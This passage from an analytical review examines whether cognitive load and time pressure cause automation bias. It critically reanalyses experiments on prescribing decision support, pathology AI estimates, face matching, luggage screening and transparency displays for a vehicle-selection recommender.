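Another weakness of the interruption results is that Lyell and colleagues excluded cases in which students never triggered the interruption, presumably because they did not open the drug information. This removed 36 of 120 cases without support but only 4 of 120 with incorrect support. The interrupted no-support group in the table is therefore a selected one, probably with fewer of the students who were least inclined to check.

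### Lower load among students who missed errors

In a 2018 paper on the same experiment, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera found that students reported significantly higher cognitive load in the complex cases than in the simple ones, and that decision support reduced load in the complex cases. Students who made omission errors reported lower load than those who did not, both with incorrect support and with no support. If overload had caused the omission errors, the students who made them should have reported higher load.

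The 2018 finding is weaker evidence against the load explanation than it may seem. The experimenters controlled how complex the cases were but not how much load each student experienced, so the low ratings could have come from something else that differed between students who missed errors and those who caught them.

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera think the students who missed errors put too little mental effort into the task because people are "cognitive misers" who prefer the least effort. This is plausible, but students who missed errors without decision support also reported lower load. They had no alerts to rely on, so a general lack of effort or interest would have to explain at least part of the pattern.

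The low load could also result from missing the error. A student who notices that a medicine may be unsafe has to read about it, compare the warning with the patient's history and decide what to leave out. That student would end up doing more work than one who notices nothing and just enters the prescriptions, even if both started with the same effort. This would explain why the pattern also appeared without support.

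Other students may not have realised that the case was difficult. Someone who does not know that a drug is dangerous for patients with kidney disease may find it easy to prescribe, however carefully they read the list. Just over half the students rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair, so some probably knew too little to recognise a problem. Their low cognitive load ratings would then reflect how easy the case seemed to them rather than a lack of effort.

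Commission errors provide some evidence for choosing between these explanations. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) point out in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* that load did not differ between students who made commission errors and those who did not. If lack of effort were the general cause of automation bias, students who accepted false alerts should have reported lower load too. The result fits better with the idea that finding a problem creates load, because a false alert gave every student a problem to deal with. Still, rejecting the alert should have taken more work than accepting it, so that explanation also predicts some difference in load.

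Load ratings taken at the end of a case cannot show whether low effort led students to miss the error or finding the error added to their load. A measure such as pupil size, taken before students reached the unsafe medicine, would help. If the students who later missed the error were already working less hard at that point, lack of effort would be the better explanation. If the difference appeared only once some students had found the error, the extra load would be a result of finding it.

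A more recent study also suggests that low ratings of mental burden do not necessarily mean a tool has helped clinicians reason well. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI system. With the system, they reported less mental burden and more confidence, even in cases where they changed a right answer to a wrong one or kept a wrong answer.

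The same caution applies to the review's suggestion of reducing load. In the prescribing experiment, decision support reduced load in complex cases, yet students still missed 26.7 percentage points more errors when the support was wrong than when they had no support. Load may even have fallen because students checked less, which would be very different from the relief that a clearer screen is supposed to bring.

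### How much the students checked

The prescribing system recorded which entries students opened in the drug reference and for how long. These records show more directly than load ratings whether students checked. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera analysed the records for the simple and complex cases but excluded the interrupted cases because the interruption came while students were checking.

Students opened at least one entry in 64.7% of cases. Eleven students never opened any, and 34 opened at least one in every case. Significantly fewer students looked up the unsafe medicine when support was incorrect than when there was no support. Since the experimenters controlled which cases had support, this is good evidence that the software itself led students to check less. When support was correct, students looked up the unsafe medicine about as often as they did with no support, perhaps because the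 alert drew their attention to it.

Students with incorrect support were more likely to miss the error if they had not looked up the unsafe medicine, and more likely to accept a false alert if they had not looked up the medicine it concerned. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera consider it very likely that failing to check caused these errors. However, students chose what to look up. Those with more knowledge may have been more suspicious of the unsafe medicine, and so more likely both to look it up and to recognise the problem.

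Students often made mistakes even after looking up the right medicine. Of those who looked it up, 46% still missed the error with incorrect support, compared with 35% without support. Of the students who opened the entry that contradicted a false alert, 45.9% still accepted the alert. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". These students had made some effort to check, so failure to consult the evidence cannot explain their errors. They may have skimmed the entry, or read the relevant warning without realising that it applied to the patient.

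Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera also calculated what percentage of their time on each case students spent reading the reference. The table shows the averages from their statistical model.

| Comparison | Share of time spent reading the reference |
|---|---|
| No support | 34.0% |
| Incorrect support | 26.6% |
| Correct support | 18.2% |
| Simple cases | 33.6% |
| Complex cases | 19.5% |
| Students who made an omission error | 24.7% |
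| Students who made no omission error | 28.4% |

The difference between students who missed the error and those who caught it was small: 3.7 percentage points, or about six seconds of the median 2 minutes 45 seconds for a simple case. The difference for commission errors with incorrect support was somewhat larger (23.6% compared with 29.7%). However, the analysis included only the 366 of 720 cases in which students opened at least one entry and the system recorded usable times, so it excludes students who did not check at all.

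The paper's abstract evidently has the degrees of freedom for two effects the wrong way round. For omission errors, it gives F(3, 361.914) = 4.498 and p = 0.035, but with three degrees of freedom for the effect (the first number in the brackets), p would be about 0.004. For commission errors, it gives F(1, 346.223) = 2.712 and p = 0.045, but with one degree of freedom, p would be about 0.10, which is not significant. The paper's results table has one degree of freedom for omission errors and three for commission errors, which fit the reported p-values.

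With the correct degrees of freedom, both results are only just significant. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera compared 13 versions of their statistical model before choosing one, which makes p-values close to 0.05 less convincing. The evidence that decision support reduced reading time is stronger (p < 0.001 for the overall effect).

Complexity seems to have made checking more superficial. Combining the median times with the percentages in the table suggests that students read the reference for roughly 55 seconds in a simple case with three medicines and 63 seconds in a complex case with eight. That is about 18 seconds per medicine in the simple case and 8 in the complex one. These estimates are rough because the medians and percentages come from somewhat different sets of cases.

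This part of the experiment fits the load explanation best, because extra demand went with less thorough checking, even though automation bias did not increase. One possible reason bias did not increase is that reading time per medicine is a poor measure of useful checking. Students were about as likely to look up the unsafe medicine in complex cases as in simple ones, and reading about the safe medicines would not have helped them find the error.

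Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera suggest instead that complexity might increase automation bias only up to a threshold, and that even the simple cases were above it. The high error rate without decision support makes this possible. Testing it would require cases so easy that students working alone caught nearly all the errors. If incorrect support caused little bias in those cases and much more in harder ones, that would strengthen the load explanation. A threshold can explain the lack of an effect, but the study tested only two levels of complexity and provides no separate evidence for one.

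The experiment also leaves out important sources of cognitive load. The students had no time limit and, apart from the single interruption, nothing else to attend to. The results therefore apply mainly to load from the amount of information in a case, not to load from time pressure or from several patients needing attention at once.

### Harder cases for general practitioners

The students' inexperience is another limitation, since doctors who prescribe every day may check differently. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Goddard gave 26 British general practitioners 20 written cases each, ten of medium difficulty and ten hard. In one of the medium cases, a young man had an infected elbow after a fall. The correct advice was to prescribe an antibiotic, and the wrong advice was to prescribe an anti-inflammatory painkiller such as ibuprofen, which would not treat the infection.

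The doctors wrote a prescription and rated their confidence in it. They then saw the software's advice and could change their answer. The advice was wrong in three of the medium-difficulty cases and three of the hard ones. The doctors had the right answer in 262 of 520 cases (50.4%) before the advice and 303 (58.3%) after it. They corrected 68 wrong answers but changed 27 right answers to wrong ones ("negative consultations"). Fifteen of the 26 doctors made at least one such change from right to wrong.

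In hard cases, the doctors were less often right before seeing the advice and less confident in their prescriptions. They also changed their answers more often, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The number of negative consultations did not differ significantly between hard and medium cases, which appears to agree with the students' results.

However, a negative consultation can only happen when the first answer is right, and the doctors had fewer right first answers in the hard cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors facing wrong advice start with 60 right answers out of 100 in medium cases and 40 out of 100 in hard ones. If they abandon 12 in each, the number of negative consultations is the same, but they have lost 20% of their right answers in the medium cases and 30% in the hard ones. Goddard's comparison of the numbers could therefore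 miss an increase in how easily wrong advice swayed the doctors.

The same problem affects the earlier estimate that negative consultations occurred in about 17% of the cases with wrong advice. If the doctors were right at first in about half of those 156 cases, as they were overall, they would have abandoned about a third of their roughly 79 right answers. Even so, 27 negative consultations are too few for a firm test of difficulty.

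Difficulty was also not the same as cognitive load. Goddard notes that some of the harder cases involved rarer illnesses, so the doctors may have lacked knowledge rather than mental capacity. A doctor who has never treated a disease may have good reason to defer to the software, even with ample time and attention. A simpler screen would not help that doctor much unless it also gave the information needed to judge the advice.

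Trust and experience were not clear causes either. Doctors who trusted the software more changed their answers more often, as did those with fewer years in practice. Both groups also made more negative consultations, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.07 for each). Distrust did not reliably protect doctors. Four described the software as unreliable after the experiment, but all four had changed some answers after seeing its advice, and two had changed at least one from right to wrong.

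## Time pressure and memory load in pathology and laboratory tasks

Unlike the prescribing experiments, the experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* tested time pressure by limiting how long participants had. The participants were 28 medical experts who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists. Just over half of the 28 had more than 15 years' experience.

Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure for genetic tests on tumours, because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. Pathologists normally estimate it by eye because counting the cells takes too long, and their estimates vary widely.

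The experts first judged the images without AI. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images had a 10-second countdown. The AI was a real cell-detection program, so its errors were realistic. It was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

### Errors with and without a time limit

The table shows the main results. Errors are in percentage points, so an expert who answered 40% when the right figure was 25% had an error of 15.

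| | No time limit | 10-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in negative consultations | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Average reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The experts were significantly more accurate in the round with AI. The time limit made no significant difference to accuracy across both rounds (p = 0.19). In the round without AI, the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.045), which looks for an effect only in the expected direction. Pathologists make these estimates quickly anyway, so 10 seconds may not have put them under much strain, which would make the experiment a weak test of the load explanation.

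The 38 negative consultations mentioned earlier, in which experts moved to the wrong side of 25% (the threshold for one type of DNA sequencing), were split equally between timed and untimed images. This is not strong evidence that time pressure has no effect, because an increase in the rate of negative consultations from 7% to 11% could have gone undetected. A rough calculation that treats the assessments as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about four percentage points either side of zero.

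When experts abandoned a right answer for a wrong one, their final estimates were on average 8.4 points further from the truth under the time limit. *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes that time pressure made automation bias more severe, though not more frequent. However, the researchers did not test this difference for significance because each group had only 19 cases. The errors also varied a lot. The same kind of rough calculation gives an interval from about 4 points smaller to 21 points larger under the time limit, so the difference could easily be chance.

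### How far the advice moved people

An expert can move towards the AI's estimate without crossing the 25% line. To capture such movement, researchers often use a measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI's figure is 40%, and the pathologist's final answer is 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20), or 0.5, because the pathologist moved halfway to the AI's figure. The weight is 0 if the person ignored the advice, 1 if they adopted it completely, and negative if they moved away from it.

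In the pathology experiment, average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the time limit, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.017). The researchers also used a regression to predict each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's. Without a time limit, the coefficients were 0.57 for the expert's first estimate and 0.41 for the AI's. With the limit, they were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. The researchers describe this shift towards the AI's estimate as anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number you have seen.

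Giving advice more weight need not produce more negative consultations. In the example, the pathologist who started at 20% would finish at 29.6% with a weight of 0.48 and at 30.8% with a weight of 0.54. Both answers are above 25%, so both are wrong if the true figure is 15%. An increase of 0.06 changes whether the answer is right only when the answer at the lower weight was already very close to 25%.

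The same arithmetic casts doubt on the researchers' explanation that the errors were larger because hurried experts relied more on the AI. An extra weight of 0.06 moves the final estimate by 6% of the gap between the expert's estimate and the AI's. Even if the two were 100 points apart, the shift would be 6 points, less than the 8.4-point difference between timed and untimed errors. Reliance may have risen by more than average in those particular cases, or the difference may be due to chance.

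The measure also counts some ordinary inconsistency as reliance on the AI. People rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, especially two weeks apart, and the experimenters used a version of the formula that ignores the direction of movement. They did this because the original formula can give values below 0 or above 1. The adjusted version divides the distance between the two estimates by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the AI's figure. If the pathologist in the example had finished at 15%, the original formula would give −0.25 because the answer moved away from the advice. The adjusted version would give 5 ÷ (5 + 25), or about 0.17, which looks like mild reliance.

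The regression keeps the direction of movement, but it can't separate the effect of the AI from that of a second look, because everyone did the round with AI second and no group repeated the task without it. An expert who had underestimated a sample in the first round might judge it better the second time, and so move towards an accurate AI estimate without using it. Some of the negative consultations may have a similar explanation, because an expert whose first answer was 27% could easily give 23% the next time. A group that did both rounds without AI would have shown how often estimates change in this way.

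Reliance on the AI varied more with experience than with the time limit. The researchers sorted the experts into four bands, from under 5 years' experience to over 15, and reliance was 0.06 lower with each step up. The most experienced group would therefore rely on the AI about 0.18 less than the least experienced, three times the effect of the countdown. This is a correlation among 28 people, only two of whom were in the lowest band. The experts also relied more on the AI when they felt more confident in the answers they gave with it, but the AI's advice may have caused that confidence.

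### When more weight on advice is reasonable

Relying more on advice is not in itself a bias. If the true figure in the example is 40%, moving from 20% to 30% halves the pathologist's error, but if it is 15%, the same move triples it. The weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases, so it does not indicate whether the pathologist was right to move. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of what its researchers call "cognitive surrender", in which AI answers helped people when correct and harmed them when wrong.

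The best weight to give an aid's advice depends on how accurate the person and the aid are. If neither tends to err in one direction and their errors are unrelated, that weight is the person's average squared error divided by the sum of the person's and the aid's average squared errors. If the two are equally accurate, each should get a weight of 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites research that treats 0.5 as roughly rational for independent advice and finds that people typically give such advice a weight of only about 0.3.

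A time limit makes people's own estimates worse but leaves the AI's unchanged, so people should rely on the AI more when they are timed. If the AI's typical error were 13.6 points, the same as the experts' without a time limit, the best weight to give its estimate would be 0.5 for untimed images. For timed images, where the experts' own error was 15.3 points, the best weight would be 15.3² ÷ (15.3² + 13.6²), or 0.56. This rise of 0.06 matches the one in the experiment. The match depends on an invented figure for the AI's error, but it shows that relying more on the AI under time pressure could have been a sensible response to being less sure.

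The calculation also assumes that the person and the aid make unrelated errors, which is often untrue. If a pathologist and an AI both mistake the same inflamed cells for tumour, their agreement adds little. Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, models a worker who does not notice this overlap and so counts the shared evidence twice. A more capable AI can make such a worker less accurate. Giving the AI too little weight may partly offset this double counting.

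From data on people working with AI models, Ozdaglar estimates that they gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, even though AI assistance raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points. The right level of trust would have added about 2.6 more points with the stronger model (GPT-4o) and almost nothing with a weaker one (Llama-3.1-8b). People like these would often do better if they relied on the AI more.

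The main question for automation bias is whether people can tell good advice from bad. The pathology researchers divided the assessments by whether the AI or the expert's first estimate was closer to the truth. The AI's coefficient was 0.74 when the AI was closer and 0.30 when the expert was, so the experts seem to have relied less on poor advice but not ignored it. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because an expert who improves on a second look will move towards the AI mainly when the AI is closer to the truth. The researchers did not report these coefficients separately for timed and untimed images, which would have shown whether time pressure made the experts worse at telling good advice from bad.

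### Time limits with other tasks and aids

A face-matching experiment with more participants produced a similar result and a clearer effect of time. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people recruited online whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

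Participants changed their answer for 17.7% of pairs after a 2-second view and 14.8% after a 10-second view, partly because their first answers were worse after a short view, so they disagreed more often with a system that was usually right. Across all three time limits, the changes raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, which was still well below the accuracy of the system alone.

The system gave a wrong verdict on only six of the 78 pairs, two for each time limit. On these, accuracy fell by 44% of its initial level with 2 seconds, 45% with 5 seconds and 31% with 10 seconds. The load explanation predicts this pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.29). With only two wrong verdicts per time limit, Hua and colleagues could not tell whether time pressure affects the acceptance of errors. They also found no significant effects in an earlier version of the experiment,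 which used pairs that proved too easy.

The participants could not check the system's verdict, because the photographs disappeared before it was shown. A shorter view could therefore affect their reliance on the system only by leaving them with weaker evidence of their own, not by making them check less. Consistent with this, when the system was wrong, they switched to its answer for 33% of the pairs on which they had been guessing, but for only 7% of those on which they had felt sure. Uncertainty about one's own answer can thus increase reliance even when checking is impossible.

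In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues had participants look for targets in a simulated drone task with help from an automated aid, and varied the time available and the aid's reliability. People with less time depended on the aid more, which improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was unreliable. *Stuck on Suggestions* also cites an earlier conference paper, *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), as evidence of greater dependence under time pressure.

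The harm from the unreliable aid matters because it is hard to explain as sensible use of advice. If people had relied more on an aid only when it deserved it, time pressure should have changed their reliance on the unreliable aid very little. Still, some of the harm may come simply from hurrying, which would also affect people with no aid.

*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) reports two experiments on airport luggage screening in which people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to look for threats in X-ray images. Some had a highly reliable aid, some a less reliable one and some none. When the advice came before the image, time pressure harmed performance with or without an aid, but when it came after people had inspected the image, time pressure harmed only those without an aid.

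*Stuck on Suggestions* cites this study as a case where time pressure reduced reliance, in contrast to the drone research, but the study's abstract does not report that. It reports that time pressure never improved overall performance and that people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. They could have done worse by overruling correct advice, accepting wrong advice, or both.

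In a follow-up, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) recorded how 45 novices searched X-ray images of bags, with either 5 or 10 seconds for each bag. Participants moved a small window over a hidden image, so the researchers could measure how much of it they inspected. Each person did half the task alone and half with an aid that was right 85% of the time and gave its verdict before the search.

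Accuracy was 83.7% when people had 5 seconds and 90.4% when they had 10. People were slightly less accurate with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%), and they searched less before deciding that a bag was safe. The aid's effects on accuracy, response time and the amount searched did not differ significantly between the two time limits. Of the time-pressure experiments here, this one comes closest to a full comparison of high and low load with and without an aid. Its main weakness for this purpose is that accuracy covered all bags, and the aid missed only one threat in every 60, which is too few misses to measure omission errors.

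| Study | Aid | Chance to check the advice | Result with less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | Very accurate on about half the images | Image visible with the advice | More reliance, same number of negative consultations |
| Hua and colleagues | 92.3% accurate | None, as the photographs had gone | More changed answers, no significant rise in accepted errors |
| Rice and colleagues | High or low reliability | Some time to evaluate the advice | More reliance, which did harm when the aid was unreliable |
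| Rieger and Manzey | High or low reliability | Advice before or after inspection | No improvement in overall performance |
| Rieger and colleagues | 85% accurate | Search after the advice | No sign of greater reliance |

Rieger and colleagues suggest three reasons why their result differs from the drone research. The earlier experiments set much tighter time limits, which may have forced people to follow the aid. Their own aid was only moderately reliable, and their task was fairly easy. Someone who can find 88% of the right answers alone gains nothing from deferring to an aid that is right 85% of the time. In the face-matching experiment, by contrast, people were right about 65% of the time alone and had a far better aid.

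The effort of checking differs too. A luggage screener with 5 seconds can still search part of the bag, and a pathologist with 10 seconds can still look at the tissue. People may respond differently to a time limit that rules out any useful check. These experiments do not vary the effort of checking separately from the time allowed, so they can't show which matters more. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, instead vary how much the display explains.

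### Load on memory

A deadline is an imperfect test of cognitive load because it also reduces the time for looking at the evidence, which would cause errors even in someone with plenty of working memory to spare. A more direct test is to give people something else to remember while they decide.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling users' algorithm trust*, varied cognitive load and time pressure in the same experiment. Fifty-one students estimated weights and received advice from an algorithm. They used the advice more under time pressure but rated their trust in it lower afterwards. Cognitive load had no significant effect on how much of the advice they adopted. Time pressure again had an effect in a further study of 54 people.

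This result suggests that time pressure may increase reliance in some way other than by overloading working memory, although a study of 51 people could have missed a modest effect of load. Use and rated trust moved in opposite directions, so trust ratings are a poor substitute for observing what people do. The experiment measured reliance in general, not whether load made the students more likely to accept wrong advice.

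*Trust in AI Under Pressure*, a September 2025 conference poster by De Marco, Indraccolo and colleagues, reports the opposite effect of load. Participants were given 36 dilemmas about entertainment, practical matters such as law and money, and moral choices. For each one, they chose between an answer labelled as an AI system's and one labelled as a human expert's. One group had to memorise eight digits before each dilemma and recall them after choosing. That group chose the AI's answers more often.

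Remembering eight digits takes up much of most people's working memory, so this manipulates load more cleanly than a countdown does. However, the experimenters assigned the AI label to answers at random, so choosing the AI's answer was no more likely to be a mistake than choosing the human expert's, and many of the dilemmas had no correct answer. The result shows that participants under load preferred one source of advice over another. It does not show automation bias, because they had no way to check either answer.

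Load might also have a slower effect, by changing what people learn from an aid's mistakes. Someone busy with another task might notice an error but not lower their trust afterwards, and then accept the next error. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examines whether load interferes with only some of the ways people update their trust from trial to trial, and its subtitle refers to "evidence for selective pathway effects". The paper is about trust, so connecting such effects to accepting wrong advice would take a further step.

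*Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (Rejc, 2026), a Vienna master's thesis, reports two laboratory studies that looked at wrong advice. Participants did practical tasks with augmented reality, which overlays digital information on what the user sees. In the first study, 18 people had guidance from a highly accurate language model and 18 had none. Higher mental workload was associated with lower trust, especially among those with the language model.

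In the second study, the model gave 18 people some wrong instructions. Those who trusted it more followed the wrong guidance more often and performed worse. Eye tracking also suggested that they checked less. Trust fell after the early errors and then levelled off. The study measured actual acceptance of wrong advice, but Rejc measured workload without varying it, so the findings cannot show that load caused the overreliance. If anything, the two studies together point away from a simple version of the load explanation, because busier people trusted the guidance less and more trusting people followed wrong guidance more often. This inference is tentative because the groups were small and each study used different people.

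*Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations* (Cao, 2026) is a much larger planned trial, registered in August 2026, with about 600 participants, half in China and half in the United States. Each will complete eight reasoning and decision tasks with AI recommendations. The trial varies whether each task is easy or difficult and whether the recommendation is correct, and its main outcome is whether the participant gets the right answer. It is due to end in February 2027, and the registration contains no results.

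With about 4,800 answers, the trial should detect much smaller effects than the experiments with students or pathologists could. It will show whether wrong recommendations reduce accuracy more, relative to right ones, when tasks are difficult. But every task comes with a recommendation, so there are no unaided answers for comparison. People need more help on difficult tasks, so losing correct advice will probably reduce their accuracy more there. A wider gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice would therefore not by itself show more automation bias.

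## Displays that show how the advice was reached

If people accept wrong advice because checking it takes too much mental work, showing them the aid's reasoning should reduce both their load and their automation bias. Researchers use the term transparency for displaying the reasons, data or uncertainty behind an aid's advice. Psychologists at the University of Western Australia have tested it in a series of experiments with nearly the same simulated task, so the results are unusually easy to compare.

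### Choosing a vehicle for a mission

Participants decide which of two uninhabited vehicles (drones that travel by air, land or water) to send to a search area. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it, and lower scores are better. Percentages show how much each score counts in that mission. Symbols on a map mark conditions such as rain, which change a vehicle's scores only if they lie on its path. A program called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A, and the participant accepts it or chooses the other, Plan B.

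An invented mission shows how the two versions of the display differ. Suppose travel time counts for 80% and the vehicles are equal on everything else. Vehicle 1's travel time is 20 and vehicle 2's is 24, but rain on vehicle 1's path adds 6, so vehicle 2 is the better choice. The Recommender doesn't account for the rain, so it proposes vehicle 1.

The low-transparency display shows the recommendation and how heavily the Recommender weighted each score. The high-transparency display adds which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each score, with bar graphs of its calculations. In this mission, the graph would show bars of 20 and 24, with a green border around the shorter one and no rain symbol above it. A participant who compares the graph with the map can see that the rain is missing, but one who reads only the graph will find a justification for the wrong vehicle. The graph can make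 verification quicker, but it comes from the same faulty calculation as the advice, so it is not independent evidence.

The experimenters record how often participants accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. The second rate is the important one for automation bias. They also measure decision time and ask participants to rate their workload, their trust in the Recommender and how usable it is.

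### Right advice accepted, wrong advice rejected

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students 200 missions each, half with each display, and up to 25 seconds per mission. The students knew that the Recommender was only "reasonably reliable", and it was right in 75% of missions.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
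| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Usability rating (0 to 100) | 58 | 61 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one for wrong advice. (One table in the paper swaps the two acceptance rates, but the paper's other results confirm the order given here.) The more transparent display slightly lowered perceived workload and barely changed how participants responded to wrong advice. The share of correct decisions rose from about 82.5% to 86.5%, almost entirely because participants accepted more correct advice.

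The paper's claim of improved accuracy rests partly on a measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong, known as d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(right advice accepted) − z(wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The averages in the table give a d′ of 1.08 + 0.58 = 1.66 with low transparency and 1.34 + 0.61 = 1.95 with high transparency. The paper's own figures, 1.81 and 2.15, are averages of the students' individual d′ values. About nine-tenths of the increase from 1.66 to 1.95 comes from the first term. People using an aid can therefore have a much higher d′ and still follow its wrong advice as often as before.

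The students also became more biased towards agreeing with the Recommender, but they agreed more often because they accepted more of its right advice. Negative bias scores mean a lean towards agreeing. A student with the average d′ for the transparent display, 2.15, would have made the most correct decisions with a bias score of ln(1/3) ÷ 2.15, or −0.51, where 1/3 is the ratio of wrong to right advice. The students' average was −0.39, so they could have made more correct decisions by agreeing even more. This assumes that accepting wrong advice is no worse than rejecting right advice, which would often be untrue outside the laboratory.

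The main experiment had no group without an aid, but the students first did 20 practice missions alone. They got about 17% of these wrong, compared with 28% of the missions with wrong advice under low transparency and 27% under high transparency. That suggests automation bias of about 11 percentage points under low transparency and 10 under high. These estimates are rough because the students were still learning during practice, the missions with wrong advice may have been harder, and running out of time also counted as an error. The students rated their workload at about 4.2 in practice, so even the transparent display did not make the task feel easier than working alone.

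Other experiments with similar tasks have had mixed results. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite one by Bhaskara and colleagues in which transparency led people to reject wrong advice less often. They also describe *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), in which participants knew before each block of missions how reliable the aid would be. Transparency helped them reject wrong advice when they expected low reliability, but not when they expected high reliability. People may check an explanation for mistakes only when they already expect some.

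### Transparency when time is short

A display that works by relieving overload should help most when people are under pressure. Tatasciore and Loft tested this by giving participants either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. The 12-second limit was demanding, since students in the other study took about 11 seconds on average when they had 25. The shorter limit reduced accuracy and raised perceived workload.

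Greater transparency improved accuracy, trust and usability ratings, but it did not offset the harm from time pressure. Tatasciore and Loft conclude that time pressure can affect how people process the extra information. An explanation takes time to read and compare with the map, so the people who most need help may be the least able to use it. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that transparency did not change workload in this experiment, and that it again helped people accept right advice more than it helped them reject wrong advice.

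The result is evidence against transparency as a remedy for time pressure, but weaker evidence on whether load causes automation bias. The display did not lower workload here, so the experiment could not show how lower workload would have affected the bias.

### Less checking without better decisions

Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, directly measured whether participants verified the advice. Participants could check it with a calculator, but they paid a financial penalty for doing so. The experimenters also varied the financial risk attached to each decision.

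Participants with the more transparent display verified the advice less often. Their decisions were no more accurate, and their workload was no different. Transparency also removed the extra time that participants otherwise took over high-risk decisions. Loft and colleagues count less checking and faster decisions as benefits, which is reasonable if the aim is to make equally good decisions with less work.

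The same result is worrying for a measure meant to reduce overreliance. Transparency is supposed to help people check the advice, but here they checked less and their decisions were no more accurate. The display may have given them what they would otherwise have worked out on the calculator, in which case they lost nothing by skipping it. Or they may have trusted the advice because it came with an explanation. Equal accuracy is consistent with both possibilities. The time saving is safe only while the display reveals the mistakes that an independent calculation would have caught.

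When more money was at stake, by contrast, participants verified more, rejected more wrong advice and reported a higher workload. If high workload in itself made people accept wrong advice, they should have rejected less of it. The higher ratings probably reflect greater mental effort, because higher stakes made mistakes more expensive but did not change the calculation needed to avoid them. In the prescribing experiment, catching an error could have caused the higher load that students reported. Here the experimenters set the stakes in advance, which makes it more likely that people caught more errors because they tried harder.

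### Letting people ask for the explanation

People might read an explanation more carefully if they had asked for it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students. The students chose the display in some missions, and the experimenters chose it in others. The Recommender was right in 80% of missions.

Students chose the more transparent display in only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, even though asking for it took no extra time and did not clutter the screen. In the first experiment, 12 students never chose it and four always did. Students tended to want more information for missions they found harder. They had rated those missions 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty, compared with 3.9 for the rest.

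Students were no more accurate when they could choose the display than when either display was fixed. In the first experiment, having the choice also raised perceived workload, possibly because choosing is itself a small task. Students accepted correct advice more often when the transparent display was fixed (92%) or optional (91%) than when they had only the basic one (88%). They did not reject significantly more wrong advice when the transparent display was available. They rejected the most with the basic display, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

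Higher stakes did not change accuracy or how often students chose the transparent display, which weakens the case that higher stakes reliably reduce automation bias. The fixed transparent display did not improve overall accuracy in these experiments either. But when Tatasciore and colleagues pooled their group's studies, the display improved accuracy, sped up decisions, lowered perceived workload and raised trust. The benefits seem real but too small or variable to appear in every experiment.

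### Icing warnings and confidence ratings

Earlier aviation researchers studied whether an aid should recommend an action at all. In one simulator experiment, 27 pilots each flew 20 approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that recommended a response. Accurate information from either display helped. Inaccurate information made pilots perform worse than those without an aid, especially if they had the command display or the type of icing was unfamiliar.

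Unlike the drone studies, this study had a group with no aid, so it tests automation bias directly. A status display leaves the pilot to work out what to do, so its apparent advantage came from giving the pilot more work. But with only nine pilots per group, the comparison between the two displays is imprecise.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, found that pilots benefited from seeing how far to trust an icing aid at each moment. Thirty instructor pilots flew 28 simulated approaches each. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated estimate of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work and were better at judging the aid's accuracy.

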